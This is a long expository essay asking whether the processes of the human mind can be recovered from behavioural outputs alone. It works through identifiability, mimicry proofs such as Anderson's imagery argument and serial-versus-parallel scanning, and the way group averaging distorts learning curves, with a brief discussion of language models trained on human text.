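# Can the Workings of the Human Mind Be Learned from Human Outputs Alone?

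## What it would mean to recover a mental process from its outputs

Psychologists, economists and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence try to work out how people think from what people do. Most of their evidence consists of the options people chose, the answers they gave, how long they took and the sentences they wrote. These records are output-only data, because they come with no direct record of the mental process that produced them. The generating process is the sequence of internal states and operations that led to the choice or the sentence. The question is whether a learner (a scientist, a statistical procedure or a machine) could recover the generating process, however much output-only data it had, or could only learn to predict further outputs well.

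Showing that a system predicts people well does not show that it works as they do. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, imagine a flawless modelling machine that has all the results of an experiment on alcohol and reaction times. Given the number of beers a new volunteer, Kim, has drunk, the machine predicts the exact distribution of Kim's reaction times. If its data included brain scans, it could predict Kim's scan too. Its owners would still not know which brain regions keep reactions fast, or where a drug would have to act to offset the beer.

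### Two people who alternate

Suppose two people each type A or B repeatedly, and each letter appears on a screen. One, the counter, keeps track of the trial number and types A on odd trials and B on even ones. The other, the reverser, ignores the trial number, starts with A, and then each time looks at the last letter on the screen and types the opposite one. Both records run ABABAB forever.

The record does not show which person is keeping a count and which intends to reverse. The count is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps determine what is observed. Beliefs and memory states are also latent variables. The two people are observationally equivalent because they give the same distribution of outputs for every input in the data under consideration. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) gives the same definition in symbols: two models are equivalent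 when p(x | a), the probability of the observations x given the inputs a, is the same in both for every possible x and a.

Now an experimenter steps in. On trial 4 both people type B, and the experimenter changes the letter on the screen to A.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (overwritten) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | A | B | A | A | A | B | A | B |
| Reverser | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | A |

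The counter carries on as before. The reverser's later answers all change, and from trial 5 the two records are opposites.

The overwrite is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see its effects. An intervention overrides the usual cause of one variable and leaves the other causal processes alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates this with a gas grill. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it sets the flame directly, whatever the position of the knob. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, while the knob and the gas level stay as they were.

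The overwrite has to change the variable the person is using, though. A reverser who relied on memory of the last keypress and ignored the screen would answer as before and be mistaken for a counter. Even an overwrite that changes the right variable can't distinguish every process. A third person might flip a mental switch on every trial without counting, and the overwrite would leave that person's answers unchanged, just as it would the counter's. Telling those two apart would take another intervention, such as announcing a false trial number to someone who relies on the announcements.

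### More data and different data

A million more trials of undisturbed alternation would not help distinguish the counter from the reverser, but one overwritten trial would. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for networks of two-valued variables. The bound depends on how often two models that both fit the observations perfectly can disagree about the results of interventions. Whatever method a learner uses, at least one of the models that fit would, if it were the truth, give the learner an expected error of at least half the largest such disagreement. This is because the observations are the same whichever model is true, so the learner's guess cannot depend on which one it is, and no guess can be close to both of two models that are far from each other. If the missing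 situations never arise in ordinary observation, more observations do not lower the bound. The counter and the reverser disagree about every trial after an overwrite, so no method can guarantee predicting those trials better than a coin toss.

Statisticians call a process or latent variable identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give the formal condition that two settings of a model's parameters can produce the same distribution of observations only if they are the same setting. They illustrate it with coins. An ordinary biased coin's bias is identifiable because it equals the long-run share of heads. But if the coin is a computer program that draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and prints heads when the number is above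 zero, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a spread of 2 gives about 69 per cent heads, and so does a mean of 3 with a spread of 6. Unlimited flips would therefore reveal the ratio but not the mean or the spread. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) concludes that no data-driven procedure can tell such settings apart. A better method of estimation would not help, because the problem lies in the model and the kind of data.

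Researchers often settle for identifiability up to a stated set of harmless changes. If they don't care about the units of the hidden number, the ratio may be all they need. Which changes are harmless depends on the question. Rescaling a latent quantity is usually harmless, but swapping a counter for a reverser matters a great deal to anyone who studies memory.

When several processes fit the data, a learner that has to name one must rely on its inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions, explicit or built into its design, that make it prefer one explanation over the others. A learning program given only the previous answer as input will find a reverser in the ABAB record, while one given only the trial number will find a counter, and both fit the record perfectly.

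Khanzadeh and colleagues produced the same situation with image classifiers. They used pictures of handwritten digits in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit, so a network could succeed by reading either shape or colour. After training on 60,000 examples, standard networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the colour-based labels differed from the shape-based ones. The researchers then chose edits on which the remaining explanations disagreed and discarded the explanations that failed. They needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is on the initial list. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every listed explanation relied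 on, twenty random checks refuted 69 per cent of the certificates that covered it.

### Levels of description

People use the word "process" for different levels of description, which causes a good deal of disagreement. In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level is what the device computes and why. A register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately doesn't change the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these constraints define addition. The middle level is how the register adds. It includes a representation, such as decimal or binary digits, and an algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, such as the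 register's wires and transistors. A child who adds column by column may follow the same algorithm as the register on different hardware.

Marr thought the levels only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each, so that someone could know exactly what a system computes and have little idea how. He did not conclude that behaviour is useless as evidence about algorithms. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they are short of information or close to their limits, and he reported that mainly perceptual experiments had persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes was not the brain's, and that their second roughly was. The theory of what the brain was computing stayed the same throughout. (The scheme has its critics. One, writing in *Marr's Three Levels*, finds it promising but misleading.)

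The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn draws a related distinction in *What is Cognitive Science?* Two systems are weakly equivalent when they have the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent when they also produce that behaviour by the same algorithm over the same representations. Computers do arithmetic in binary, using operations different from those taught in school, so a computer and a pupil who always reach the same totals are only weakly equivalent.

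In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller discusses an example from Owen Flanagan, another philosopher. A computer returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged but returns 126 for 6. One program that does this computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and adds n. Another computes the same product and adds 2n − n. Someone who saw only the first five outputs might conclude that the computer simply repeats its input, and the sixth would correct that mistake. But no further output could show which of the two programs is running, because both give the same output for every input. This makes them weakly equivalent. Strong equivalence would also require their intermediate states to match one for one, in the same order, and they don't, because the second program performs a doubling and a subtraction that the first does not. Flanagan was inclined to accept both programs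 as explanations of the computer. Buller objected that they are incompatible accounts of what happens inside it, so at most one is true.

Weak equivalence also depends on which inputs are considered. The counter and the reverser are weakly equivalent as long as nobody alters the letters on the screen, but they no longer are once an altered letter counts as an input.

### Four things "recovery" could mean

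With these distinctions in hand, "recovering the process" could mean any of the following:

1. Predicting behaviour: forecasting what people will do in situations like those in the data.
2. Recovering the function computed: knowing which output goes with which input across the whole range, including inputs nobody has tried, and what the mapping is for.
3. Recovering the algorithm and representations, which amounts to strong equivalence.
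4. Recovering the physical mechanism, meaning the cells and circuits that carry the algorithm out.

The answer may differ for each kind of recovery. Pylyshyn describes a sealed box that sends English text in Morse code as electrical pulses. Someone who watched it for a long time without knowing this would find that a double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. Two short pulses stand for *i* and one for *e*, so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". It disappears when the box sends German or French, though the wiring is unchanged. A program that reproduced the regularity would be easy to write and would predict the box's English output very well. It would achieve the first kind of recovery but not the second, and Pylyshyn judged that the pattern revealed next to nothing about how the box works.

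For machines that imitate people, the most important gap is between the second and third kinds. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI model may match humans at Marr's top level, by solving the same task, and still rely on different representations and search strategies. For the fourth kind, a string of As and Bs would look the same whether neurons or transistors had produced it.

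Language models are relevant because they learn from human text, an enormous store of output-only data. Developers cut a large, fixed collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network with many adjustable numbers, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this across the whole collection produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or another specialised system by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems in fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. This changes the target from the text a person would have written to an answer that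 a person approves of or that passes the computer's check. A post-trained model is therefore a poorer guide than a base model to what human text alone can teach.

Five views compete over how much of the generating process a learner could recover:

- Different processes can produce identical behaviour, so no quantity of outputs is enough to pick out the one that people use.
- Data pooled from many people describe a blend, and the process that fits the blend best may be one that no individual follows.
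- Human text depends so heavily on what its writers believed, wanted and reasoned that a learner cannot predict it really well without modelling those causes.
- Hidden causes are recoverable from outputs alone when they meet certain conditions, which mathematicians have stated and proved sufficient.
- There is no single hidden process to recover, because several descriptions of a mind can be equally correct.

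## The case that different processes can produce identical behaviour

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked how much an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, considers machines with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter feeds in a series of inputs, sees an output after each one, and tries to work out how the states are connected. Moore concluded that such experiments can at best determine the machine up to weak equivalence, so they cannot distinguish two machines that give the same outputs for every series of inputs.

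Two push-button lamps can behave identically even if they have different numbers of internal states. One lamp has two states, off and on, and each press switches it between them. The other has four states in a ring, alternately dark and lit, and each press moves it one place round. The second lamp's two dark states are equivalent, because the same number of presses from either one gives the same result, light or dark. Its two lit states are equivalent for the same reason. Merging equivalent states turns the four-state lamp into the two-state lamp. Every finite machine has a smallest equivalent of this kind. An experimenter who sees only the machine's behaviour can find at most that smallest equivalent, and so cannot tell whether the real lamp has two states or four hundred.

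Finding even the smallest machine takes some prior knowledge. A lamp might work normally for a thousand presses of its switch and then stay dark for good, and someone who stopped testing at 999 would have no way of knowing. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* gives the general result that no algorithm can identify every machine from its behaviour when the number of states is unknown, although a large share of machines can be identified.

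Knowing the maximum number of states helps a great deal. If a machine has r states and no two are equivalent, r − 1 inputs are always enough to tell any two of them apart. One can treat two rival machines with at most r states each as halves of one machine with up to 2r states, so if their behaviour ever differs, some series of 2r − 1 inputs will show it. Someone who knows that a lamp has no more than four states therefore needs only seven presses to learn how it will always behave. But no number of presses will show whether the lamp has two states or four.

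### Translating one representation into another

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about how the mind represents a scene that someone imagines, such as a living room. Imagery theorists such as Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn thought that people store visual information in a spatial format, much as a picture does. Propositional theorists, including Pylyshyn and the psychologist John Anderson, thought that people store it as abstract statements (the lamp is to the left of the sofa), in the same format they use for the meanings of sentences. Anderson nevertheless argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could not settle the question.

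Anderson began from a point that Pylyshyn had also made, that a representation alone predicts nothing. A theory also has to describe the processes that use the representation, and experiments can only test the two together. Paivio had asked people which of two things is larger, such as a lamp or a zebra. People answered faster when the sizes were further apart, and Paivio took this as evidence for a picture-like format. Anderson replied that a proposition can contain a size as a number, and that a process comparing two such numbers might also be faster when they are far apart. Neither format predicts the effect without an assumption about how the comparison works.

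Anderson then made the argument general. Take any theory with these parts:

- a set of internal states;
- an encoding process E, which turns a stimulus S into an internal state E(S);
- a transformation T, which turns one internal state into another;
- a decoding process D, which turns an internal state into a response.

Now take a different representation, and let f be a translation that pairs each state x of the first with exactly one state f(x) of the second. The reverse translation is f⁻¹. A rival theory that uses only the second representation needs its own processes, and they are easy to write down:

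- E*(S) = f(E(S)): encode the stimulus as before, then translate;
- T*(y) = f(T(f⁻¹(y))): translate back, transform as before, translate forward;
- D*(y) = D(f⁻¹(y)): translate back, then respond as before.

Suppose a stimulus puts the original system into state x. The system transforms x into T(x) and gives the response D(T(x)). The same stimulus puts the rival into state f(x). The rival's transformation turns this into f(T(f⁻¹(f(x)))), which equals f(T(x)) because f⁻¹ undoes f. The rival's decoding then converts f(T(x)) back to T(x) and gives D(T(x)), the same response as the original. This holds for any number of transformations in a row, because after each one the rival's state is still f applied to the original's state.

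The translation must not lose any information. A code that recorded only "a tilted letter" could not mimic one that recorded the angle of the tilt, because it would have one state where the other had many. Anderson called this condition the preservation of internal distinctions. He also required that the translation f and its inverse both be computable. He thought pictures and propositions met both conditions, because everyone in the debate accepted that propositions could express all the information in a picture.

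The argument also covers reaction times, but only with an added assumption about speed. The rival goes through a matching series of steps, so if each step takes as long as its counterpart, the two systems respond equally fast. T* may involve translating back and forth as well as doing the original work, so Anderson had to assume that the rival could run fast enough to fit the extra work into the same time. He wrote that knowledge of the brain might one day rule that out, but in 1978 nobody knew enough to do so.

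His worked example came from experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the imagery model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros that show which squares are filled. The system turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored copy. In the propositional model, the letter is a list of statements giving the lengths of its lines, where they meet, and the angles of the main points from the letter's axis. Under the general method, the system would redraw the letter from the list, turn the drawing a little and write out a new list. But the new list would differ from the old one only in the angles, so the system can skip the drawing and change the angles directly.

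Suppose a letter is 90 degrees from upright, and each step covers 5 degrees and takes 10 milliseconds. Both systems need 18 steps and 180 milliseconds. At 45 degrees both need 90 milliseconds, and their times match at every other tilt an experimenter might try. One could object that small steps are arbitrary in a system that stores the angle as a number, because it could change that number to its final value in one step. Anderson replied that turning a grid in small, slow steps is no less arbitrary.

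He concluded that behavioural data alone could not decide between pictorial and propositional representations. He thought physiological data could settle the question, for example if a grid on the surface of the brain matched the picture, but he considered such a discovery unlikely.

Anderson thought researchers might find out how many codes people use, even if they could not find out what the codes were like. Some experiments suggested that people match simple and complicated shapes equally fast, although complexity slows them down when they match verbal material. A theory with a single code could reproduce this pattern only by assuming that people have an ability they use on shapes but not on words. Anderson called that assumption "outrageously inefficient". He was less sure of the experiments. In one, Cooper and Peter Podgorny found no effect of complexity on recognition time for polygons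 with 6 to 24 corners. But the decoys for the more complicated polygons had more corners out of place, so people could have spotted them while remembering a smaller share of the shape.

He also did not think psychologists should stop building models. Most models make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model equivalent to it. He thought no existing theory of imagery came close to explaining all the results, so it would be an achievement to find even one that did.

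### One at a time or all at once

Anderson thought behaviour might also be unable to settle whether the mind handles several items one after another (serially) or all together (in parallel). The best-known evidence came from an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People memorised between one and six digits, then saw a test digit and pulled one of two levers to show whether it had been in the set. From a base of about 400 milliseconds, their average response time rose in almost a straight line, by about 40 milliseconds for each extra digit. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, at about 40 milliseconds each.

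A serial scanner would produce such a line. Suppose each comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average and the times are exponentially distributed, so that a comparison still under way has about a 1 in 40 chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has already taken. If the test digit is not in the set, the scanner has to check every digit in the set before answering. Four digits take 160 milliseconds on average and six take 240, plus the time needed to see the test digit and pull the lever.

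A parallel scanner works on all the digits at once, dividing a fixed capacity among them. With four digits, each gets a quarter of the capacity, so each would take 160 milliseconds on average if the shares never changed. Each digit's chance of finishing in the next millisecond is then about 1 in 160. The chance that one of the four finishes is four times as large, or about 1 in 40, so the first comparison finishes after 40 milliseconds on average. The scanner then divides its capacity among the remaining three. Each now has a 1 in 120 chance per millisecond, and three times 1/120 is again 1/40. With two digits left, the chance is 2 × 1/80, which is also 1/40, and the last digit gets the whole capacity, so its chance is 1/40 too.

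So a digit finishes every 40 milliseconds on average, exactly as in the serial scanner. The distributions of total time are also identical. With exponential times, the work already done on a digit has no effect on how much longer it will take, so each wait is independent of the earlier ones and follows the same distribution. In both scanners, the chance that a wait lasts longer than t milliseconds is e^(−t/40), and the total time for four digits is the sum of four such waits. Both scanners therefore have about a 24 per cent chance of finishing all four within 100 milliseconds and a 57 per cent chance of finishing within 160. If the serial scanner takes the digits in random order, even a record of which digit finished when would look the same.

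Sternberg had considered parallel scanning, but he had ruled out a different version, in which each digit is compared at its own speed regardless of how many others there are. The table gives the average scanning time in milliseconds for all three scanners.

| Digits in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 |
| Parallel, speed per digit unaffected by the others | 40 | 60 | 73 | 83 | 91 | 98 |
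| Parallel, fixed capacity shared among the digits | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 |

The middle row rises because the scanner has to wait for the slowest digit, and a larger set is more likely to include a very slow one. The rise gets smaller with each added digit, though, and Sternberg's data did not bend this way, so he was right to reject that scanner. But his data could not rule out the scanner in the bottom row.

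*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) reviews what followed. Within a few years, several researchers, including Townsend, had described parallel models with limited capacity that produced straight lines. By 1977, he and Dirk Vorberg had each proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. Townsend concluded that a rising straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited, and that either kind of process could produce it. A flat line is much better evidence of which process is at work. It points to parallel processing, because Sternberg's serial scanner would have to speed up from 40 milliseconds per digit to less than 7 to check six digits in the time it takes to check one.

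Townsend also complained that many researchers in 1990 were still treating straight lines as proof of serial search. Some noted the problem but called the process serial anyway, for simplicity or by convention. He warned that researchers soon come to accept such a convention as fact.

### The cost of the translation

Anderson's argument soon drew two critiques in *Psychological Review*, which had published it. In one, *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusion. He listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function links the states of one theory to those of the other. No such function exists if the theories draw different distinctions. He also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that analogue theories of imagery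 seem to differ from propositional ones in this way.

Even when a translation exists, it may be too slow. Suppose one theory holds that people store numbers as digits and another that they store them as tally marks, one stroke for each unit. The translation between them is perfect, so Anderson's recipe applies. To multiply two numbers, the tally system translates them into digits, multiplies them and writes out the answer in strokes. For two three-digit numbers, the digit system does 9 single-digit multiplications and the tally system writes up to 998,001 strokes. For two five-digit numbers, the digit system does 25 single-digit multiplications, nearly three times as many, while the tally system writes up to about ten billion strokes, roughly ten thousand times as many. If the tally system wrote one stroke at a time, at a speed that made the two systems equally fast on the small problem,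 it would be far slower on the large one. It could keep up only if it wrote faster by just the right amount whenever the numbers got longer.

Letter rotation is an easier case for Anderson because changing the angles directly avoids the translation. He said he had always found simpler versions of T* in practice, but his proof does not guarantee them. It shows that some process over the second representation gives the same responses. We would have to work out for each pair of theories whether that process could also give the same response times at plausible speeds.

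The other critique was Pylyshyn's, and Anderson answered both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). Pylyshyn continued the dispute in *Rules and Representations* (1988), where he compared two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. The first calculates the times from an equation, while in the second they depend on how many operations the system has performed. He argued that any working psychologist would prefer the second because it explains why some answers take longer. A tally system whose pen changes speed to fit the data is like the first theory.

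Pylyshyn used the term "relative complexity evidence" for evidence of this sort, in which harder problems should take longer if a theory has the steps right. Buller reports that Pylyshyn considered it the main kind of evidence cognitive scientists have for choosing among programs with the same behaviour. It works better for some programs than for others. One of Flanagan's two programs does an extra doubling and subtraction for every input, which adds the same amount to every response time, as a slightly slower keyboard would. The digit and tally systems are easier to tell apart because the gap between their response times grows with the size of the problem. In both cases the inference depends on an assumption about how long each basic operation takes, which cannot be derived from the response times themselves.

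Pylyshyn also objected, on more philosophical grounds, that a well-defined claim about what goes on in someone's head is true or false even if nobody has yet thought of a way to test it. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the choice between pictures and propositions is meaningless. It is less helpful to a learner that has only the outputs, because the learner still needs data that would differ depending on which claim is true.

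### Slowing down one part at a time

Townsend described experiments that do provide such data for serial and parallel processing. The idea goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, who in the nineteenth century estimated how long a mental step takes by timing people on a task with the step and on one without it. In 1969 Sternberg proposed slowing the step by changing the conditions, instead of removing it. Townsend and others then worked out what results various arrangements of steps would produce.

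Suppose a person sees two letters side by side and has to say whether either is an X. If neither is, the person must check both before answering no. The experimenter can dim the left letter, the right letter or both. The crucial assumption, known as selective influence, is that dimming a letter slows only the processing of that letter. Say a clear letter takes 100 milliseconds to process on average and a dim one takes 200, again with exponentially distributed times.

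A serial process adds the two times, so dimming the left letter slows the response by 100 milliseconds whether or not the right one is dim. In a parallel process that waits for both letters, the slower one determines the response time. Dimming the left letter then adds less time if the right one is already dim, since the person would often have been waiting for the right letter anyway. If both letters are Xs and the person can answer as soon as they recognise either, dimming the left letter adds more time if the right one is already dim. The person can usually answer from a clear letter when the other is dim, so the full delay occurs only when both are dim.

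| Process | Both clear | Left dim | Right dim | Both dim | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both letters needed | 200 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Parallel, both letters needed | 150 | 233 | 233 | 300 | −17 |
| Parallel, either letter enough | 50 | 67 | 67 | 100 | +17 |

The last column shows how much the effect of dimming one letter changes when the other is already dim. This interaction is the time with both dim, minus the two times with only one dim, plus the time with both clear. The exact figures depend on the times being exponential, but the signs do not. Townsend reports proofs that all independent parallel processes give a negative interaction when every part must finish. The test always shows two letters, so it also avoids the question of how much a scanner slows down as the number of items grows, which undermined the inference from Sternberg's line.

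The word "independent" matters because the capacity-sharing scanner in the earlier example does not process the two letters independently. When it finishes one letter, it moves the freed capacity to the other, so dimming the left letter keeps the right one at half speed for longer. Because the scanner works at full capacity until both letters are done, it takes 300 milliseconds on average to check a clear letter and a dim one, the same as the serial scanner. Its four averages are 200, 300, 300 and 400 milliseconds, so its interaction is zero, and an experimenter who used only trials with no X would call it serial.

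Trials on which both letters are Xs would expose it, provided that both scanners stop at the first X they recognise. A serial scanner that starts with either letter at random takes an average of 100 milliseconds when both letters are clear, 150 when one is dim and 200 when both are dim, so the interaction is still zero. The sharing scanner also averages 100 milliseconds when both are clear and 200 when both are dim, but it averages only 133 when one is dim, because it usually recognises the clear letter first. Its interaction is therefore +33. A serial scanner could match these averages by starting with the clear letter two times out of three, but it would need information about which letter was clear before examining either, and its times would still be distributed differently.

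One weakness of the method is that a factor meant to slow one part may affect another, and researchers often can't check this directly. Another is that the evidence for serial processing is a failure to find an interaction, and a small or noisy experiment is likely to miss an interaction even if it exists. Townsend noted doubts of this kind about some studies that reported no interaction, and he recommended combining several methods because each relies on different assumptions.

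### Equivalent on which measurements?

Pylyshyn credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with observing that people who call two theories equivalent usually mean only that the theories agree on some part of the evidence. The two scanners, for example, match on Sternberg's response times, the whole distribution of those times, and the effect of dimming on trials with no X, but they differ on trials with two Xs. Mimicry proofs of this kind hold for a stated set of measurements, and adding a measurement can end the equivalence.

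Anderson's rival models are harder to separate because he built them to match step for step. If dimming a letter slows a step in the imagery model, we can suppose that it slows the matching step in the propositional model by the same amount. Factor experiments can therefore show how the steps are arranged, but not the format of the information they work on. To rule out one of the formats, a researcher would need independent grounds, perhaps from studying the brain, for saying which operations people can perform and how fast. Anderson wrote that when the operations of two systems match one for one, he was inclined to agree that the distinction between them is almost meaningless.

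Pylyshyn wanted to keep the distinction, and he described one way it can show up in behaviour. Suppose a set of 30 rules and a set of 40 would generate exactly the same behaviour, and someone claims that a person follows the 40. This is a claim about what is in the person's head, and it gains support if individual rules can be learned or dropped while the others stay in force, as happens with traffic rules and rules of etiquette. A record of someone learning or dropping a single rule might fit only one of the two sets, even though both would fit a record of settled behaviour.

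Much therefore depends on what the output-only data contain. Experimenters can time every response, slow one part of a task and change the instructions so that a different step determines the answer. Most written text has no record of how long each word took, and no experimenter manipulated the task while the writer worked. Text covers a vast range of situations, but it provides less information about which steps ran in what order than Sternberg's reaction-time measurements do.

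## The case that pooled data hide individual processes

Moore's machines and Anderson's rival codes are a problem even for a learner that studies one system at a time. Psychologists usually pool many people's records, which can produce a pattern that none of those people followed.

Suppose ten people each try the same kind of problem ten times. The first is right from trial 1 onwards, the second only from trial 2, and so on up to the tenth, who is right only on trial 10. Each person jumps from never correct to always correct, but the group's score climbs in a straight line from 10 per cent on trial 1 to 100 per cent on trial 10, as it would if each person's skill grew by a tenth per trial.

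A group of ten gradual learners, each with a 10 per cent chance of a right answer on trial 1, 20 per cent on trial 2 and so on, has the same straight line as its expected curve. Someone who sees only the curve could not tell which kind of group produced it, however many learners were added.

Patrick Suppes drew the same contrast in *Mathematical concept formation in children*. In the all-or-none model he describes, a child's curve stays flat until the child learns, then jumps. Pooling the children's data produces a gradual curve because different children learn on different trials.

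Averaging over occasions can mislead in the same way. A child might answer half of a set of sums from memory, taking one second each, and the other half by counting, taking five seconds each. The average is three seconds, but a theory of a three-second process would describe none of the child's answers.

### Which curves survive averaging

Murray Sidman, a behavioural psychologist, warned in a 1952 note that the curve for a group's mean can differ in form from the curve of every individual in the group. According to *Sidman or statistics?* (2021), he held more generally that group statistics give no information about how individual subjects behave. He was also wary of statistics on a single subject, because they can hide variability from conditions the experimenter failed to control.

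The next year Keith Hayes proposed a remedy, the backward learning curve. The researcher lines up the records at the point where each subject mastered the task, instead of at trial 1, and averages backwards from there. For the ten jumpers, the backward curve stays at zero and then jumps to 100 per cent.

The leap proves little, because lining up the records at each person's last error makes the score zero on that trial and perfect afterwards, whatever the process. The trials before the last error are more informative, because the jumpers never get one of those right, whereas the gradual learners are right more than half the time on the trial just before their last error.

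William Estes gave the problem its standard treatment in 1956. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports his warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. He also worked out which kinds of function keep their form when averaged. Suppose each person's score after x trials is a + bx + cx², with different values of a, b and c for different people. The group's average score is then a polynomial of the same form, and its values of a, b and c are the averages of the individual values. *Growth Curve Analysis* calls this property dynamic consistency and recommends polynomials partly because they have it.

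Averaging preserves the form of some other functions but can change what their parameters mean. If each person's score is b log(cx), the group's average score still rises in a straight line against log x, but the c that fits the group need not be the average of the individual values. If each person's curve is exponential but people learn at different rates, the average curve is not exponential.

These results only support inferences from individuals to the group. If everyone improves in a straight line, so does the group, but a group can also improve in a straight line when nobody in it does, as the ten jumpers show.

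Estes wanted psychologists to keep using group curves. A researcher can start with a hypothesis about individuals, work out the group curve it implies and check that curve against the data. A mismatch counts against the hypothesis, but a match doesn't rule out other hypotheses that imply the same curve.

Researchers have continued to pool data despite this old warning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* points out that one of its authors had published forward learning curves for humans, macaques and pigeons, which could make the sudden discovery of a rule look gradual. *Revisiting Hebb* (2026) raises the same doubt about a well-known memory effect, in which people get better at recalling a list that is repeated among new ones. Almost every experiment shows gradual improvement when researchers combine participants' data, and they usually conclude from that combined curve that the memory itself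 strengthens gradually.

### Sudden learning in animals

Randy Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam tested the point on animals in 2004 by reanalysing individual records from several standard experiments. Pigeons had learned to peck a light that signalled food, rabbits and rats to blink at a signal, rats to go to a food hopper or find their way round a maze, and mice to find a platform in a pool of water. The group curves had the textbook shape, a steady rise that gradually levels off. But most individual animals went from the untrained level of responding to near the trained level in an abrupt, often step-like change, and they did so at different times.

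To measure abruptness, the researchers fitted each record with a Weibull function, an S-shaped curve with separate settings for when the rise comes and how steep it is. If an animal reaches half its final rate of responding on trial 100, it goes from 10 to 90 per cent of that final rate between about trials 15 and 332 with a steepness of 1, but between about trials 79 and 116 with a steepness of 8. A group of steep individuals with widely scattered midpoints can produce a shallow average, so the slope of the group curve doesn't measure how fast any animal learned. Gallistel and his colleagues recommended measuring how long each animal took to start responding. They suggested that an animal might decide to respond once it has enough evidence that the signal predicts food.

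Justin Harris fitted the same function to the records of individual rats learning to approach a food tray and got a different result. Responding often began late but then rose relatively gradually. Another model fitted each rat's record just as well. In this model, a hidden strength of association grows from the first trial, by smaller and smaller amounts, and the rat responds only once that strength passes a threshold. Responding that starts late is therefore compatible with learning that began on the first trial. Individual records avoid the distortion that averaging adds, but more than one process could still have produced the behaviour.

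### The law of practice

The second case concerns people, and it undermined what psychologists had treated as a law. Practice makes people faster, with large gains early and smaller ones later. For decades, psychologists described this pattern with a power function, in which each doubling of practice removes a constant fraction of the time a person can still save. The main rival was an exponential function, in which each additional trial removes a constant fraction of that time.

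The choice matters because theorists built models of skill to produce the power law. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, for example, every trial leaves a memory, and the memory retrieved fastest supplies the answer. The theory predicts a power function because each added memory shortens the expected retrieval time by less than the one before.

When researchers average the learning curves of people who each improve exponentially, the result can look very like a power function. Suppose two people each start 1,000 milliseconds slower than their best possible time. In each block of practice, one cuts the remaining gap by half and the other cuts it by a tenth.

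| Time above best (ms) | Start | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 31 |
| Slow learner | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 729 | 656 | 590 |
| Average | 1,000 | 700 | 530 | 427 | 359 | 311 |
| Fall in the average | | 30% | 24% | 19% | 16% | 13% |

The average curve slows down even though each person learns at a constant rate, because the fast learner soon has little left to gain and the later part of the curve mostly reflects the slow one. With many learners, the average can match a power function exactly. If a person with learning rate α has e^(−αN) of the original gap left after N trials, and learning rates follow an exponential distribution with mean r, then the average gap is 1/(1 + rN) of the original. This is a power function of practice if one counts from 1/r trials before the start.

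In a survey published in 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort checked which function fits individual people's data. They covered 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better than the power function in every unaveraged data set, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power function. These findings removed much of the support that the group curves had seemed to give to theories such as Logan's.

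Later work found that the exponential does not fit everyone either. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues, including Heathcote and Mewhort, note that both functions assume that gains shrink steadily from the start, and that some people's gains clearly do not. In most of the tasks they examined, the evidence favoured a delayed exponential, which allows for a slow beginning.

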